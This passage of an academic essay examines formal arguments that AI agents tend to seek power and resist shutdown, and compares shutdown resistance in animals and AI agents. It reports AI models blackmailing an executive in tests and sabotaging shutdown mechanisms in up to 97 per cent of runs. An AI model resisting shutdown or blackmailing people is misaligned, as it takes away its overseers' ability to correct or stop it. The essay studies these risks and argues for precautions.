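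Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that a billion dollars would help with many of a person's goals, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument must define what it means to promote a goal, for example, as raising the probability of achieving it. A mathematical version of the argument has to address both points.

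### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved part of the claim for an idealized agent. The agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function sets the numerical reward it collects in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown and remain in state Off forever, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. The three states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders, and the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time.

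| Off | A | B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Accept shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Accept shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. Swapping the rewards of Off and A turns each case where shutdown is best into one where staying on is best. The first row becomes the third, and the second becomes the fifth. Shutdown can therefore never be best in more cases than staying on, whichever three numbers we start with. If the agent could settle in any of nine states by staying on, and all the rewards differed, staying on would be best in nine cases out of ten.

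Turner and colleagues count "most reward functions" by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. They prove that at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller, provided that the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller.

They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the reward the best policy can get from there onward. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward Off gives. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

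The same reasoning covers the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. If we keep the rules but replace the score with arbitrary rewards, avoiding an immediate death is still the best choice under most of those rewards, because death leaves the player in a single final state. The proof does not depend on whether the player is made of silicon or cells, so it would also apply to an animal that behaved optimally.

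The theorem does not show that such agents would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents.

### Whether training resembles shuffling

Developers do not choose a reward function by shuffling values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling these values produces someone who prefers robbery, but a normal upbringing makes that outcome unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder means that most shuffled versions favour a crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept that some versions may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good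 reward function.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller describes shutdown. He replaces the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions then favour Dreamland. If that predicts how real agents would behave, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would treat all Dreamland states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

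The effect appears even in the small example. If the agent can choose whether the switched-off machine shows a red, green or blue light, Off becomes three states. There are now five states in total, and if their rewards all differ, shutdown is best in three cases out of five. Physicists can change a magnet's lattice without changing its critical exponents, but here a trivial change in the description reverses the result. The count is informative only if the states differ in ways that training could lead an agent to care about.

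Another objection is that trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly answered it in 2022 by extending the result to many decision procedures that are not optimal. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is an improvement because chance more plausibly decides among goals that fit the training rewards equally well than among all possible goals. The result still requires an assumption about which of those goals the agent acquires.

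Training can produce goals that nobody intended. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad doubts that a language model would make such a mistake, and reports that GPT-4o refused a suggestion to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. That refusal is weak evidence, because the models that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's tests could presumably also have explained why blackmail is wrong.

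### Agents with random goals

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's goals are random, and still finds little support for Bostrom's list. In a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three options, the agent has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each, so no option is close to certain. Gallow does find biases toward options that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present goals, and toward options that allow more choices later.

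The bias toward later choices resembles Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose an agent sees 20 prizes, one a day, and can take that day's prize or wait. If its preferences among them are random, the first day's prize is its favourite one time in 20, so it waits on the first day 95 per cent of the time.

This bias can work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random goals is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also warns that an option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

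Even the bias toward keeping one's goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that means-end rationality requires agents to pursue the goals they have, and that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so changing a goal doesn't violate this requirement. This shows that dropping a goal need not be irrational, but an agent that still has the goal could foresee the change and act to prevent it.

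Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to the sceptics by defining power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. Suppose that if a robot is off, someone else will make coffee with probability 0.3. If the robot stays on, it can leave the probability of coffee at 0.3 by doing nothing, raise it to 0.9 by making coffee, or lower it to 0.05 by hiding the beans. Staying on is better for a robot that wants someone to have coffee and for one that wants nobody to have any. Only a robot with no preference would be indifferent. Tarsney proves that when an option widens the range in every direction, an agent with random goals chooses it with probability 1 and will accept some risk to get it.

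Gallow and Tarsney disagree mainly because they describe outcomes differently. In the coffee example, the robot cares only about the coffee. Gallow also allows an agent to care about how an outcome comes about, including whether the agent had to stay on. A robot that preferred to be off could reasonably accept shutdown and give up its influence over the coffee. Tarsney's assumption seems reasonable for a machine built for one job, and less so for a system with many concerns.

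Tarsney also acknowledges that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one option rarely gives an agent more power in every respect. The prediction should work better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids relying on random goals by treating a human's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal. It concedes that this argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so cannot predict behaviour.

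Thorstad's main concern is also how strong the tendency to seek power is. To conclude that AI threatens humanity, we would have to show that agents want power enough to disempower everyone else. Most people want money, for example, but few rob banks to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation-states may seek power without destroying every rival because they give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The formal results therefore support a tendency to seek power only in agents that fit their assumptions, and they don't show how strong it is.

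### Navigation and repair in cells and machines

The biologist Michael Levin and his colleague Chris Fields compare systems by how they solve problems instead of by their goals. They describe cognition as skilled navigation toward a goal through a space of possible states, which can be physical positions, body shapes or patterns of gene activity. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, including Fields and Levin, add a second process in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026). In this process, called remapping, a system revises its internal representation of the space. They propose that navigation and remapping are invariants of cognition in cells, animals and AI systems.

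Hartl and colleagues give the example of the planarian flatworm. Barium blocks certain channels in its cells and makes its head degenerate. The worm then grows a new head that has altered gene activity and tolerates barium, even though planarians do not encounter barium in the wild. Hartl and colleagues regard the worm as navigating the space of gene activity. They compare this with language models, whose successive layers adjust the representation of each word to fit its context, and with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in small steps. All of these systems reach a result through repeated correction.

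Hartl and colleagues treat claims about cognition as predictions about which methods will influence a system: rewiring it, resetting its target, rewarding it or giving it reasons. Their proposal encourages useful experiments because researchers can try these methods on a worm or a language model without first deciding whether either has a mind.

But the two invariants are shared descriptions with no measured number attached. Hartl and colleagues come closer to physics when they suggest near-criticality as a "candidate universal setpoint" for such systems. They cite evidence from brains but give no exponent that brains share with cells or AI systems. Hidden inputs can also produce similar signs of criticality in brain recordings.

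Repeated correction is also too common to identify a risk. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature but does nothing to prevent being switched off, and a diffusion model stops after a set number of steps. A system would correct for a shutdown as it does for other disturbances only if its target included staying on, and the two invariants do not determine whether the target includes that.

### Organisms and assigned goals

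Hossaini (2025) argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that organisms, unlike present AI systems, function primarily to survive. A bacterium captures energy from its surroundings, makes the compounds it needs and reproduces, and it would fall apart without this activity. AI systems work on goals that people assign to them. Hossaini also argues that intelligence does not itself motivate behaviour, so greater intelligence alone would not make a system independent or hostile.

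Hossaini sees more danger in simple machines that acquire the traits of organisms. A machine that drew energy from its environment and built its own replacements could spread like zebra mussels, even without intelligence. Hossaini therefore proposes engineering standards that limit how machines seek energy, audits of energy use to detect self-maintaining systems, and containment plans modelled on those for epidemics.

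An AI system with assigned goals may still resist shutdown, even without a built-in drive to survive. Russell's robot, for example, has a reason to stay on until it has delivered the coffee. Because that reason disappears when the job is done or another robot can do it, we should expect resistance at different times than we would from an animal, whose drive to survive does not depend on any one task.

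Engineers may also change where goals come from. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a set of seven capacities, including planning, learning and acting without outside control, each of which comes in degrees. A sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner both have these capacities only to a low degree overall. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, and the agents themselves form only the sub-goals, but that agency in general does not require this.

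### Resistance to shutdown in an animal and an AI agent

Resistance to shutdown is specific enough to check against the five requirements for a shared universality class.

The first requirement is a clear observable. Sedating an animal resembles pausing an AI system, and death resembles permanent deletion, although nobody can switch an animal off and on again. An experimenter could train a rat to press a lever for food, sound a tone before sedating it, and provide a second lever that cancels the sedation. An AI agent could be given a task, a warning of shutdown and the ability to disable the shutdown script. The observable would be the share of trials in which the rat or the agent prevents the interruption.

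*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Palisade Research, 2025) reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, and that the rate depended on the wording of the prompt. There seems to be no matched experiment on animals to compare with these results.

The second requirement, a common coarse-graining, is missing. Researchers could describe both the rat and the agent by the value of the task, the downside of resisting and the chance of success. They could then fit one S-shaped curve to both sets of choices, but such curves fit many choices between two options. Nobody has a procedure for deriving these three variables from the rat's neurons and the agent's network weights.

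Instrumental convergence is the obvious candidate for the third requirement, a reason for convergence. Meeting that requirement would take an argument that differences between agents matter less as some scale increases. Capability might be that scale, and Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power offers some support for this. But no theorem establishes how quickly the differences would stop mattering, and nobody has shown that animals and AI systems respond to shutdown more similarly as they become more capable.

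The fourth requirement is that the relevant parameters match. At least five differences could affect the result.

| Candidate parameter | Animal | AI agent | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of goals | Selection favoured survival and reproduction | People set most final goals | The agent may resist only for the sake of a task |
| Self-maintenance | Needs a continuous supply of energy | Its stored weights survive without power | A pause may cost the agent little |
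| Copying | Has one body | Many copies can run at once | Losing one copy may not matter, or copies may protect one another |
| Speed | Acts at roughly its handler's pace | Can act many times before an operator responds | The agent's resistance may succeed more often |
| Training history | Learns from rewards and punishments during its life | Training may reward finishing a task or obeying a stop signal | Resistance may rise or fall |

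One such difference can make two systems with the same decision rule behave in opposite ways. Suppose an animal and an AI agent both value finishing a task at 10, and resisting an interruption always works but reduces that value to 8. If the interruption would kill the animal, complying leaves it with 0, so it does better to resist. If the AI agent has a 90 per cent chance of restarting and finishing later, complying leaves it with 9 on average, so it does better to comply.

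These parameters are only candidates, because nobody can check whether they are relevant in the physicists' sense without a coarse-graining procedure.

The fifth requirement is a successful prediction beyond the first match. Experimenters could predict, for example, that raising the chance of resuming the task from 0 to 90 per cent will reduce resistance by the same proportion in rats and AI agents. Until someone tests a prediction like this, similar rates of resistance could easily be a coincidence, especially since changing the prompt can change a model's rate.

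### Rare events and thresholds

Even if AI systems and living agents shared a universality class, a risk assessor would need to know much more. Universality describes typical large-scale behaviour, while serious harm often comes from rare events. For example, the central limit theorem applies both to 100 tosses of a fair coin and to 100 tosses of the loaded coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. After centring and rescaling, the number of heads has nearly the same Gaussian distribution for both coins. The table gives each coin's chance of a total far below its average.

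| Distance below the average | Fair coin | Loaded coin |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 standard deviation | 18 per cent | 20 per cent |
| At least 2 standard deviations | 2.8 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| At least 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 76,000 |

The chances are similar for ordinary results but differ by a factor of 46 for the rarest. If these totals represented the performance of two AI agents that each completed a million tasks a day, the first would have an extreme failure about twice a week and the second about 13 times a day. A few hundred test runs would probably not reveal either rate. The same limitation applies at critical points. For example, the chance that every spin in a magnet points the same way depends on the details of the lattice.

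Thresholds are not universal either. Xenon and neon share their critical exponents, but their critical temperatures are about 245 degrees apart. An assessor would want to know how capable an agent must be, or how much it must value a task, before it starts to resist shutdown. Measurements on rats could not establish that threshold for AI agents, even if both were in the same universality class. This is a more general form of Thorstad's objection that knowing an agent tends to seek power isn't enough to predict how much power it will seek.

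### What a shared tendency can justify

Supporters of the comparison can reply that precaution does not require AI systems and living agents to share the same numerical values. A zookeeper who knows that big cats tend to defend their food has reason to install a second door before measuring how often a particular tiger attacks. If a harm would be 10,000 times as bad as the burden of a fully effective precaution, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 10,000. Someone only partly convinced by instrumental convergence might still put the chance of harmful resistance above that.

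This reply is persuasive for measures that take little effort. It justifies testing agents before release for resistance to shutdown, and keeping the off-switch out of their reach. Developers also have reason to check that training does not reward finishing a task after a stop signal. Tarsney's argument supports limiting how much any one agent controls, because the tendency should be strongest where near-absolute power is within reach.

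The case is weaker for measures with serious drawbacks. A precaution a tenth as bad as the harm it would prevent is justified only if the chance of that harm exceeds 10 per cent, and neither the theorem nor the comparison with animals provides an estimate of that chance. The shared tendency also does not justify predicting how often an AI agent will resist from how often an animal does, or calling catastrophe the default outcome.

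The argument doesn't justify basing policy on the image of an animal either. Steps 1 to 4 apply to anything with goals, including companies and states, so they give no special reason to choose animals as the model for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* reviews 55 analogies for AI, including "organism" and "animal", and describes how such images can influence policy. It cites a 2011 study in which people favoured law-and-order measures more after reading about crime as a "beast" than as a "virus".
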